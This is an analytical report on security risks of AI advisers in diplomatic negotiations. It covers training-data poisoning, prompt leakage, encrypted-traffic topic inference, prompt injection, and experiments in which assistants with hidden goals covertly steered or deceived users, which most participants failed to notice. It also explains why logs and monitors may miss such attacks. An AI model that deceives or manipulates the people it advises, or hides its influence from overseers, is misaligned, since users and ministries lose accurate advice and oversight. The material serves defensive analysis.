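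Control over the training data gives only limited protection against poisoning. Anyone who suspects a trigger can search Apertus's data for it, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. But The Decoder reports that Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can read through that much text to find poisoned documents. The 250 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be one in every 36 million of Apertus's tokens. Strangers can publish in the public sources that the data comes from, and an attacker can study the published code and data to work out what would get into the training set.

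Open data doesn't remove bias either. Apertus reproduced gender and ethnic stereotypes when reporters tested it for Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. The developers also deliberately tuned its answers on sensitive topics to a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and used a second language model to judge the answers. Those values might suit a mediator better than a delegation that needs to hold out for a lower price. Someone could also have corrupted the second model.

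The largest drawback is lower capability. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss AI company Artificialy estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Swissinfo, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better, but Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS, 2026).

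Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions. It told Swissinfo that version 1.5 still lagged behind commercial models in faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer. Some of the errors came from the surrounding software, such as a retrieval system that missed the latest population figures. Liip hasn't yet used Apertus for a client.

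If a model's summary of a treaty misstates the suspension clause, the negotiator is equally badly off whether the cause is tampering or an ordinary error. For many delegations, the errors of a weaker model may well be a bigger problem than the possibility of a backdoor in a stronger one, although nobody has good figures for either.

National models also depend on other countries. CSCS trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and Singapore's SEA-LION project built one of its models on Apertus, so that model's users rely on choices a Swiss team made. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, uses computing from Google and Nvidia, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

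Ticino chose to use Apertus for translation, which it did particularly well in Artificialy's tests. A foreign ministry could likewise use a national model to translate its most sensitive papers and a stronger model for analysis, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the stronger model's supplier.

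## Who can read what negotiators tell the adviser?

Even a supplier that doesn't tamper with a model's weights may be able to read everything its users type. Negotiators' questions can reveal as much as the documents they tend to worry about, such as the minister's instructions or a legal opinion. If the fisheries negotiator asks her AI adviser to soften the clause on inspectors but not the one on quotas, anyone who sees the request learns that inspectors probably matter less to her government than quotas do. A month of requests might show the order in which she plans to make concessions.

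### Inferring a limit from four prompts

In the port example, State A would pay up to 100 a year and State B would accept 60. Suppose A's delegation sends its adviser these four prompts in one week, and someone working for B sees them.

| Prompt | What B learns |
|---|---|
| "Soften the line in our letter that calls 85 our final offer." | A would pay more than 85 |
| "What would it cost us each year to use State C's port instead?" | A's fallback is C's port, which B can also price (at about 100, say) |
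| "Draft a note telling the finance minister why 95 is still better than no lease." | The delegation would recommend 95 |
| "Does a lease at exactly 100 a year need a vote in parliament, or only one above 100?" | A is considering 100 and would like to avoid a vote |

None of the prompts includes A's limit, but together they show that it is between 95 and 100. B can therefore hold out for 95, which costs A 15 a year compared with an even split.

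Prompts are weaker evidence of a delegation's position than the telegram the Americans decoded in 1921, which authorised a specific ratio. An official may ask about terms that her minister has already rejected, or briefly try out an idea and drop it. A long series of prompts is easier to interpret, because real priorities come up repeatedly and passing ideas only once. A delegation that knew B was reading its prompts could also plant misleading questions.

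### Where the text ends up

Encryption protects a prompt only while it travels to the computer running the model. Spyware on the negotiator's laptop can read it as she types, and anyone who opens her browser later may find the whole conversation in the history.

If a supplier runs the model, the supplier's computers process the prompt as readable text and may keep logs for investigating faults and abuse. Some of the supplier's staff can probably read those logs. Courts and intelligence agencies with power over the supplier may be able to demand them, perhaps without the ministry knowing. A contract can limit how long the supplier keeps prompts, but it can't override the law of the supplier's country.

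If a ministry runs the model itself, the logs stay on its own computers, so its own staff are the most likely unauthorised readers. Much of this risk comes from retrieval, which relies on software that copies passages from documents into a searchable index. The software often has permission to read everything, so each time someone asks a question, it must check which passages that person may see. Without that check, a trainee who asks about the port talks could receive part of a cabinet paper.

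The check also depends on the permissions of the original files. Somebody may have shared a folder with the whole ministry years ago, which did no harm because nobody knew where to look, but the adviser would find it in seconds.

Persistent memory holds less text than a log, but that text carries more information for its length. If a log contains the four prompts above, the memory might contain only a note that the delegation can go to 100.

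A model fine-tuned on diplomatic cables can memorise some passages well enough to repeat them, so someone who typed the opening words of a cable might get the rest. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, list memorisation among the weaknesses that AI agents inherit from language models. Cables are harder to control in a model than in a document store that can refuse files to particular users, because the model's weights contain no record of who may see what. The ministry might have to retrain the model to remove a single cable.

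BIDD's *‘I can be a bastard too’*, an essay on ChatGPT and diplomacy, proposes private models for ministries, with access to decades of cables and secret analyses. A ministry can still restrict who sees each file if the model only retrieves them, but if the model is trained on them, anyone who can question it might be able to extract any of the material. Nobody seems to have measured how much could be extracted from a model trained on cables.

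### Diplomats who use their own accounts

A ministry can't control any of this if its staff use an adviser it didn't choose. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the diplomatic training organisation DiploFoundation, calls this "Shadow AI". According to Digital Watch's *When AI use turns dangerous for diplomats*, he argues that overstretched diplomats turn to tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, often through personal accounts, because they are fast and easy. Their prompts reveal assumptions and internal positions. Over time, the prompts add up to a detailed picture of a country's concerns, held on servers that are outside its control and may be within reach of foreign legal systems.

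Kurbalija blames the fact that a ministry can take years to develop a secure tool, while anyone can open a commercial one on a phone today. He thinks bans and awareness campaigns rarely change what people do, so ministries have to offer a good alternative that keeps prompts and documents on government systems. In his view, open-source models already make this feasible and affordable, and the real obstacle is how ministries manage their knowledge.

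Kruchoski, who spent 16 years at the US State Department, supports part of this in *Leading Edge*, an article for the Foreign Service Journal. He writes that when official tools are slow to arrive, practitioners find commercial ones themselves, and he thinks the real security risk lies in work on personal devices and consumer accounts. He gives no figure for how many people do this. He now works for a consultancy that helps organisations modernise, so he has a professional interest in faster adoption.

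The available survey, *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025), covered 39 people, mostly diplomats but also some think-tank staff and trainees. Of these, 39.5% used AI tools daily and 55.3% used text-generating tools in their diplomatic work. About half named cybersecurity as a barrier to using AI, and the same number named data privacy. The reported results don't separate approved tools from personal accounts, so they don show how much of this use is unsanctioned. The sample is also too small to represent the world's diplomats.

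Kurbalija's remedy also requires a model good enough that staff will use it. If a ministry's own model is two years behind the best commercial one, as the first version of Apertus was by one estimate, some staff will probably keep using commercial models on their phones. The State Department's StateChat is more encouraging, with tens of thousands of users, but few foreign ministries have the department's budget.

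### Working out the topic of an encrypted conversation

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a conversation without decrypting it. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces so the user can start reading before the model has finished. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the pauses between them, and these patterns vary with the kind of answer.

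In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the patterns give away the topic. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to 28 models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

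The attack scored between 71% and 100%, depending on the model, where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models scored above 98%, but their results table shows 17 above 97% and only 12 clearly above 98%. The attack identified the topic less reliably with Google's models (82–84%) and Amazon's (71–78%) than with most others.

The researchers also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. This projection is uncertain because the numbers in the paper are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated questions, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, only about one in six flagged conversations would be about money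 laundering.

For an eavesdropper on a delegation's hotel network, a much larger share of the classifier's flags would be correct, because far more of the conversations would be about the talks. If one in 20 were, and the classifier caught half of those, then about 98% of its flags would be correct even with one false alarm per 2,300 unrelated conversations. Distinguishing questions about the port lease from questions about the delegation's other work would be harder, because they resemble each other far more than a question about money laundering resembles a Quora question about rainbows.

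Whisper Leak reveals only whether a conversation is about a topic that the eavesdropper chose in advance, so it wouldn't reveal that A might pay 95. But if B had trained a classifier on questions about State C's port, B might notice that A had begun to study its fallback. An earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues reconstructed the actual text of 27% of an assistant's responses, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents.

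McDonald and Bar Or began warning suppliers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their systems in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other suppliers, which the researchers don't name, declined to make changes or never replied.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft nevertheless judges that the attack is no longer a practical risk on its Azure cloud service, although it is assessing its own product. It also suggests choosing services that send the whole answer at once. StateChat's reported suppliers include both companies, so its users probably have some protection.

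Systems without such changes may still be exposed. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from teams of AI agents doing ten kinds of task, including bargaining and contract analysis. A classifier identified the task with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In this laboratory test, every agent used the same small model, and the classifier chose only among the ten tasks it had been trained on.

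A model on the ministry's own computers can also leak its users' interests when it searches the web. Jeong and colleagues found that locally run research agents visit 70 to 140 web domains for each question. An internet provider can often see the domain names, though not the pages. From these traces, Jeong and colleagues reconstructed prompts that captured over 73% of the purpose and subject matter of the originals, by a measure they designed themselves. If A's adviser visited the websites of State C's port authority, several shipping-price services and A's own parliament, B could guess the question.

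The attack assumes that the ministry doesn't use a virtual private network (VPN), which would hide the domain names from the local provider. The VPN operator could still see them.

### Break-ins at foreign ministries

A hostile intelligence service already inside the ministry's network can read messages directly, without studying traffic patterns. The US security company Palo Alto Networks spent nearly three years tracking a group it calls Phantom Taurus. The group broke into foreign ministers' email servers and searched them for terms related to a 2022 summit between China and Arab states, according to Bloomberg's *China Hackers Breached Foreign Ministers’ Emails, Palo Alto Says* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* reports that the group's campaigns often coincide with major world events.

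In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks described another group, which had broken into organisations in 37 countries. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) reports that the victims included three finance ministries and agencies working on diplomacy and trade. Palo Alto Networks called the group state-aligned and based in Asia, but didn't accuse a particular government. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the group also probed the Czech foreign ministry in the weeks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama, but doesn't report a break-in there.

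The breach at Cuba's embassy in Washington came closest to a live negotiation. IBTimes UK's *Spying on Its Own Ally* reports that hackers linked to China began reading the email of 68 officials, including the ambassador, in January 2026. High-level talks between Cuba and the United States had begun by February. CiberCuba's *Chinese hackers break into the Cuban embassy in the U.S* (2026) suggests that the leak may have partly compromised the talks, but gives no evidence that it changed any terms.

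Ministries can be slow to detect an intruder and slow to disclose the breach. Suspected hackers had access to a South Korean foreign ministry training system for nearly ten months, until early February 2026. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the ministry told the public more than five months after detecting the breach. The system held names, email addresses and lecture videos for about 10,000 accounts. The leak involved information about diplomats, but nobody has reported that it included their negotiating positions.

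The targets in these cases are varied enough that a ministry preparing for long talks should probably plan for an intruder at some point. We can't infer from the cases how often foreign ministries suffer break-ins, because security companies publish what they happen to find and have an interest in making the threat look serious.

### One searchable store

An AI adviser could make such an intruder's work much easier. Phantom Taurus has already moved from stealing emails to searching databases. Palo Alto Networks describes a script that logs in with a stolen administrator password, runs the operators' keyword searches, and exports the matches. The operators still have to guess the right keywords and read the results.

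The in-house AI systems that ministries hope to build would make confidential information much easier to find. Manor (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, writes that diplomats see such systems as a way to analyse their emails, ministerial briefings and records of past negotiations. Kruchoski wants shared cable archives for the same reason. Someone with a stolen account could ask what the government would accept on fishing and get a short answer with the relevant documents attached.

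The difference is smaller than it would have been a few years ago, because a thief who has copied 68 inboxes can now search them with his own language model. But he has to copy them first, and moving that much data gives the ministry more chance to notice. On the other hand, a single store is easier to guard than files scattered across hundreds of inboxes and personal accounts, and the ministry can record every query made to it, although that record would also be worth stealing.

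## Would the negotiators notice?

A break-in to a ministry's network may leave traces in its logs for security staff to find, but slanted advice may leave no trace except the advice itself, so the negotiators who read it would have to notice the problem. Several experiments, mostly with members of the public making everyday choices, have tested whether people can notice such manipulation, and most participants missed it.

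### A negotiation with a sabotaged assistant

The experiment closest to a compromised AI adviser comes from a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations* (Voo, 2025). In it, 43 people role-played a corporate negotiation using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some negotiated against the AI, which played a senior human-resources professional. The others negotiated in pairs, each with an AI assistant. One member of each pair got honest help, while the other unknowingly got an assistant that seemed supportive but gave harmful advice.

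The undermining assistant significantly reduced its users' success. Voo writes in the abstract that these users "consistently" failed to detect the deception, but in the introduction that they "often" failed to detect it.

The sample was tiny. Voo reports that 95.7% of the negotiations against the AI ended in agreement, which with 43 participants must mean 22 out of 23. If each person negotiated once, the other 20 people formed ten pairs, so only about ten people had the bad assistant. Even if all ten missed the deception, the true detection rate could be as high as 26%, because ten people with that chance of noticing would all miss it about one time in 20. The thesis is also student work without peer review, and a role-play can't reproduce the preparation or the stakes of real talks.

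### Advisers with a hidden goal

Larger experiments have tested people seeking advice rather than negotiating. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant read an invented request for advice, such as which fitness tracker to buy on a budget, with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

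The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

According to the abstract, people in the financial scenarios moved to a harmful option in 62.3% of cases with the manipulative version and 35.8% with the neutral one. The results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, a gap of 33.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. For emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, the figures are 42.3% and 12.8% in both places.

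Few people said they had noticed anything:

| Version in the financial scenarios | Users who found it helpful | Users who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% |
| Manipulative | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% |

Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants about hidden motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. But the list of psychological tactics roughly doubled the share who mentioned signs of influence and didn't increase the number of harmful choices. An attacker would probably do better to give the adviser only a simple hidden goal.

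The neutral version's results help explain why sabotage is hard to spot. According to the results section, that version moved people to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases and to a harmful one in 28.3%. If honest advice goes wrong that often, a bad recommendation is weak evidence of tampering. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably give better honest advice.

The participants chose between hypothetical products without brand names, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against, whereas a negotiator usually has much more.

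### Where manipulation was weak

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, reports a much larger set of experiments, nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read cards with one-sided arguments, and the rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of those conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

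The table covers people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or the model favoured. It gives the percentage who switched sides, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | After reading the cards | After talking to the model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
| Health | 46% | 41% |

The model had its largest effect on investment choices. On health, it did no better than the cards unless the researchers told it to manipulate, which raised the figure to 55%. It had less influence over what people did with their money. Of those who talked about investments to the version told to manipulate, 60% staked a bonus on their choice, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy and health studies, neither version made people significantly more willing to give up part of a bonus.

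Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a ministry can't assume that a test on American volunteers predicts how its own staff would respond.

Because the cards were slanted too, the study measured the extra effect of talking to an AI, not the difference between an honest adviser and a corrupted one. Its most useful evidence on detection is how participants rated the chatbot for being balanced and objective. On a five-point scale, they gave it average scores of about 3.5 to 3.7 for policy and investment, although it had argued for one side throughout. For health, where it was least persuasive, the scores were around 2.5.

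Watching for emotional pressure wouldn't have helped much. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to manipulate people about public policy, 30.3% of its answers contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't told to, but it didn't change significantly more minds. The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt.

### Persuasive claims, true or false

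A corrupted adviser might also be more convincing than any human aide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, in almost 19,000 text conversations. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it was more than three times as effective at raising real donations.

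The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Participants were very bad at judging whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is worrying for a delegation that gets long, detailed briefings, because one false figure for State B's minimum price might not stand out among 36 true claims, and the number of claims could make the whole briefing more convincing.

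The professionals in this study were the persuaders, so it doesn't show that professional negotiators are easy to persuade. Knowledge of the subject reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 points to 5.4. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, but a delegation might have signed the treaty by then.

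### Over-reliance

Psychologists call it over-reliance when people follow advice more closely than its quality justifies. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people delegate too much to AI to save themselves work, even when it performs badly. Trust may also contribute to over-reliance. Sabour and colleagues found weak evidence (p = 0.09) that people who trusted AI more made somewhat more harmful financial choices.

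Members of a delegation preparing for talks have little time to check what the AI adviser tells them. Months of accurate summaries would also give them good reason to trust it, and an attacker could wait for that trust to develop. If officials recorded their own judgement before seeing the adviser's, they would at least have something to compare it with.

### Worse deals at an office market

People may also fail to notice that their AI is simply worse than someone else's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 company employees. The agents negotiated and closed deals without asking anyone, so they were not advisers in this report's sense.

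Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the real one, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals, which the employees later carried out. The comparison comes from two other versions, in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its users roughly 12 to 13%. That percentage is close to the loss in the port example, which was 10 on a fair price of 80. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

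The employees didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed them their results from all four versions side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could be due to chance, or it could reflect a modest ability to tell the difference.

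This experiment tested unequal quality, not sabotage. Haiku negotiated in its users' interest, while a corrupted adviser would work against them and might be exposed by an odd recommendation. The stakes were also only a few dollars, and a delegation would examine a port lease more carefully than an employee examines the price of a used bicycle. But the participants worked for an AI company, so unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain why they missed the difference in quality. Anthropic sells both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth buying.

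### Why results give so little warning

Diplomats have a harder time discovering bad advice from its results than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. Diplomats conclude few comparable agreements, and the consequences may take years to appear. They also can't see the agreement they would have reached with better advice.

Anyone who later asks why State A paid 90 for the port instead of 80, as in the earlier example, will find plenty of innocent explanations. B may have had a tough negotiator, or A's government may have been in a hurry.

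A patient ministry could look for a pattern across many negotiations. Suppose it knows the fair price in each one, and ordinary luck and skill make the actual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 10, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 / 10)² ≈ 31.4,

or about 32 negotiations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. After four negotiations, the ministry would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the bias.

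Less generous assumptions make the number much larger:

| What the ministry is looking for | Negotiations needed |
|---|---|
| A bias of 10, with known fair prices | 32 |
| A bias of 10, without known fair prices, by comparing talks with and without the adviser | 63 of each |
| A bias of 5, with known fair prices | 126 |
| A bias of 10 that affects only a quarter of the talks, with known fair prices | More than 500 |

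The last row may be the most realistic, because an attacker who cares about one port has no reason to corrupt the advice on everything else. A foreign ministry is unlikely to negotiate 32 similar port leases in a generation, let alone 500, and it would rarely know the fair price of any of them.

The ministry could collect cases much faster by testing the adviser on invented negotiations in which the ministry had set the fair price. These tests would catch an adviser that always overstated the other side's minimum, but they would miss a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in them, or false articles about B's port authority that the adviser retrieved only during the real talks.

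### Could an experienced team do better?

A delegation would probably do better than the people in these experiments. An official who has followed B's port authority for ten years has her own idea of what B would accept, and would probably question a minimum of 80 if she expected 60. Diplomats are also used to asking who benefits from a piece of information. A ministry can have several people prepare advice separately and appoint someone to argue against the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

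Having several readers could help a great deal. In the financial scenarios that Sabour and colleagues tested, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the simpler manipulative adviser. If five people each had that chance of noticing, independently of one another, there would be a 51% chance that at least one would notice. But colleagues who read the same briefing are likely to miss the same things. A lone reader who noticed would also have to persuade the other four, who had just read a convincing argument for the opposite view.

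People notice crude manipulation more easily than subtle manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) first tested a manipulative chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often recognised the manipulation without help. The researchers made it subtler for their main experiment, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained what its goal might be. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal than those of people who got no warnings.

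This suggests that people can resist manipulation once they know about it. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often the interface would wrongly flag an honest one. False warnings would help a spoiler who wants a delegation to stop trusting its adviser. The warnings also concerned tactics such as flattery and false scarcity, whereas an adviser can mislead negotiators without them by reporting the wrong minimum price in a neutral tone.

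Software that issues such warnings must first recognise the manipulation. Pi and colleagues had language models examine conversations between AI assistants, some of them malicious, and simulated users. When the detectors gave yes-or-no answers, they flagged almost no harmless assistants but missed an average of 73% of the malicious ones. When they scored each conversation from 0 to 10 instead, the average miss rate fell to 20% at the best cut-off. Assistants that planned their approach in advance were harder to detect. This was a short project from a 2025 hackathon, and a simulated user may not respond as a diplomat would.

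None of these experiments gave experienced negotiators a sabotaged adviser. The closest was the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which professionals tried to persuade others. *Choose Your Agent (2026)* gave people an AI adviser, coach or delegate in a multi-party negotiation game, but the researchers hadn't sabotaged any of them. Experienced teams may well catch what the public misses, but no experiment has tested this directly yet.

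## How does this differ from ordinary software security?

The people who protect a ministry's email and databases can protect its AI adviser in many of the same ways. But some of their usual methods for fixing, testing and monitoring software depend on assumptions that don't hold for a language model.

### Commands and data in a database

The closest precedent for prompt injection is SQL injection, an attack on databases that has existed for nearly 30 years. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose the ministry's archive lets visitors search by treaty title, and a carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text into a command, between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by his own command, the database treats the title as finished and runs his command, which might give him the whole archive.

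Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the title separately. The database determines what the command does before filling in the blank, so nothing in the title can run as a command. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it still works if the attacker knows about it.

Language models have no such separate place for data, because they receive instructions and documents as one sequence of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. In his view, set out in the NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, extra training and labels only add a distinction between instructions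 and data on top of a technology that doesn't make one.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. In the port example, State A's adviser is allowed to open the file containing A's limit and State B isn't, so B tries to get the adviser to use the file on B's behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage when one succeeds. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

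One rule he recommends is that a model should have no more access than the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the fisheries negotiator's adviser couldn't open her minister's instructions while reading the other delegation's draft. That would protect the instructions well, but also stop the adviser from comparing the two documents, which is probably what she wanted it for. The rule also wouldn't prevent a misleading summary of the draft, because writing the summary requires no special access.

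Ordinary computing also has flaws that nobody can remove. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out, and add further layers of protection. The NCSC post recommends much the same for language models, so security staff already have some experience of managing this kind of problem.

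### No specification for good advice

Security testers normally compare what a program does with what it should do. If the rule is that trainees can't open cabinet papers, a tester can log in as a trainee and try to open one.

Nobody can write a rule like that for the right opening offer. If an attacker moves the adviser's recommendation for the port lease from 80 to 85, no test would catch the change, because two honest experts could easily disagree by that much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) shows that even the narrower matter of what an AI agent may do is hard to specify, because rules such as "do not share sensitive data" depend on words whose meaning changes with the context, and no reliable method yet turns such rules into something software can enforce. The paper proposes controls on agents' actions and expressly leaves aside false statements and flattery, which are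 what a delegation would worry about in advice.

Some parts of the advice do have a right answer. A ministry can check whether a summary mentions the clause on suspending port access, or whether a quoted sentence appears in the draft. It can't check in the same way whether the clause matters enough to hold out for.

The lack of agreed definitions also makes flaws harder to report. For ordinary software, public catalogues give each known flaw a number, so a ministry can ask whether its supplier has fixed it. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), existing attempts to classify AI weaknesses are incomplete or inconsistent. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 82% of the AI vendors it studied had no specific policy for people reporting AI flaws. Most of these vendors seem to assume that their general policy is enough,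 which may be true for a leaked password but is less clear for an AI adviser that gives in too easily.

### Repairs that only change the odds

A typical software flaw comes from a few wrong lines of code. Once the supplier corrects them, that flaw is gone for every customer who installs the update.

A model trained never to do something may still do it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that such training works only with some probability, which depends on the input and its context. They point out that if a guard makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

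That 1% matters more in a long negotiation. Suppose each document from B has a 1% chance of misleading A's adviser, independently of the others, and B sends 100 of them over two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the supplier retrains the model and cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but B can look for wording that the retraining didn't cover, and its later documents may then succeed much more often than 0.1% of the time.

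The security company Radware describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, as an evolution of one it had reported earlier. The attack got past OpenAI's existing protections, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that if a designer narrows the list of actions permitted by rules in ordinary code, and the enforcement works, the system still blocks everything it blocked before. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that earlier protections will still work, so a ministry would have to repeat its old tests after every update.

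### An attacker whose letters you have to read

Security staff often stop an attack by blocking the sender. A can't block B's port ministry without ending the talks.

Checking who sent a document doesn't solve this either. A digital signature can prove that a draft came from B, but in this case B is the attacker. A signature would still help against a third state that forges B's letters, so A should probably insist on one.

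Software has always had to handle files from strangers, some of which contain malicious code. But a program that displays a document can work properly without the text affecting the program's behavior. An adviser's answer has to depend on the text, because a summary that stayed the same whatever B wrote would be useless. The designers therefore have to limit B's influence to the kind a careful human reader would accept, rather than remove it. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) makes a similar point about AI agents in general, which have to observe untrustworthy sources to be useful.

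A hostile text can also look routine, as the earlier email experiments showed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a polite email following up on a company restructuring. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says spotting an attack this well developed is as hard as spotting a lie.

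### Nothing wrong in the logs

When someone steals files, the ministry may find a strange login or an unusually large download. But if B plants articles about its own minimum price, A's records will show only that an authorised official asked a question, the adviser retrieved ten public web pages, and the official received an answer. Each entry is accurate, but the answer gives B's minimum as 80 when it is 60, and the log doesn't contain the true figure.

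Invoice fraud is a similar problem. When an employee pays a convincing fake invoice, the company's accounts still look in order, and it discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks to be paid. As the port example shows, a delegation may never get a comparable sign that it was deceived.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the ministry doesn't have it. SecurityBrief, citing Radware, reports that ZombieAgent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring tools might not have recorded it.

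David C recommends recording a model's full inputs and outputs and its tool use. He reasons that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts may give an early warning. This is good advice against someone who experiments on the live system, but a counterpart that practises on its own copy of the model would make its failed attempts where the ministry can't see them.

### What stays the same

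Many attackers won't bother with AI-specific attacks if they can find an ordinary security flaw. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall used an automated hacking program to attack Lilli, the AI system that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the program could read and change the entire database within two hours.

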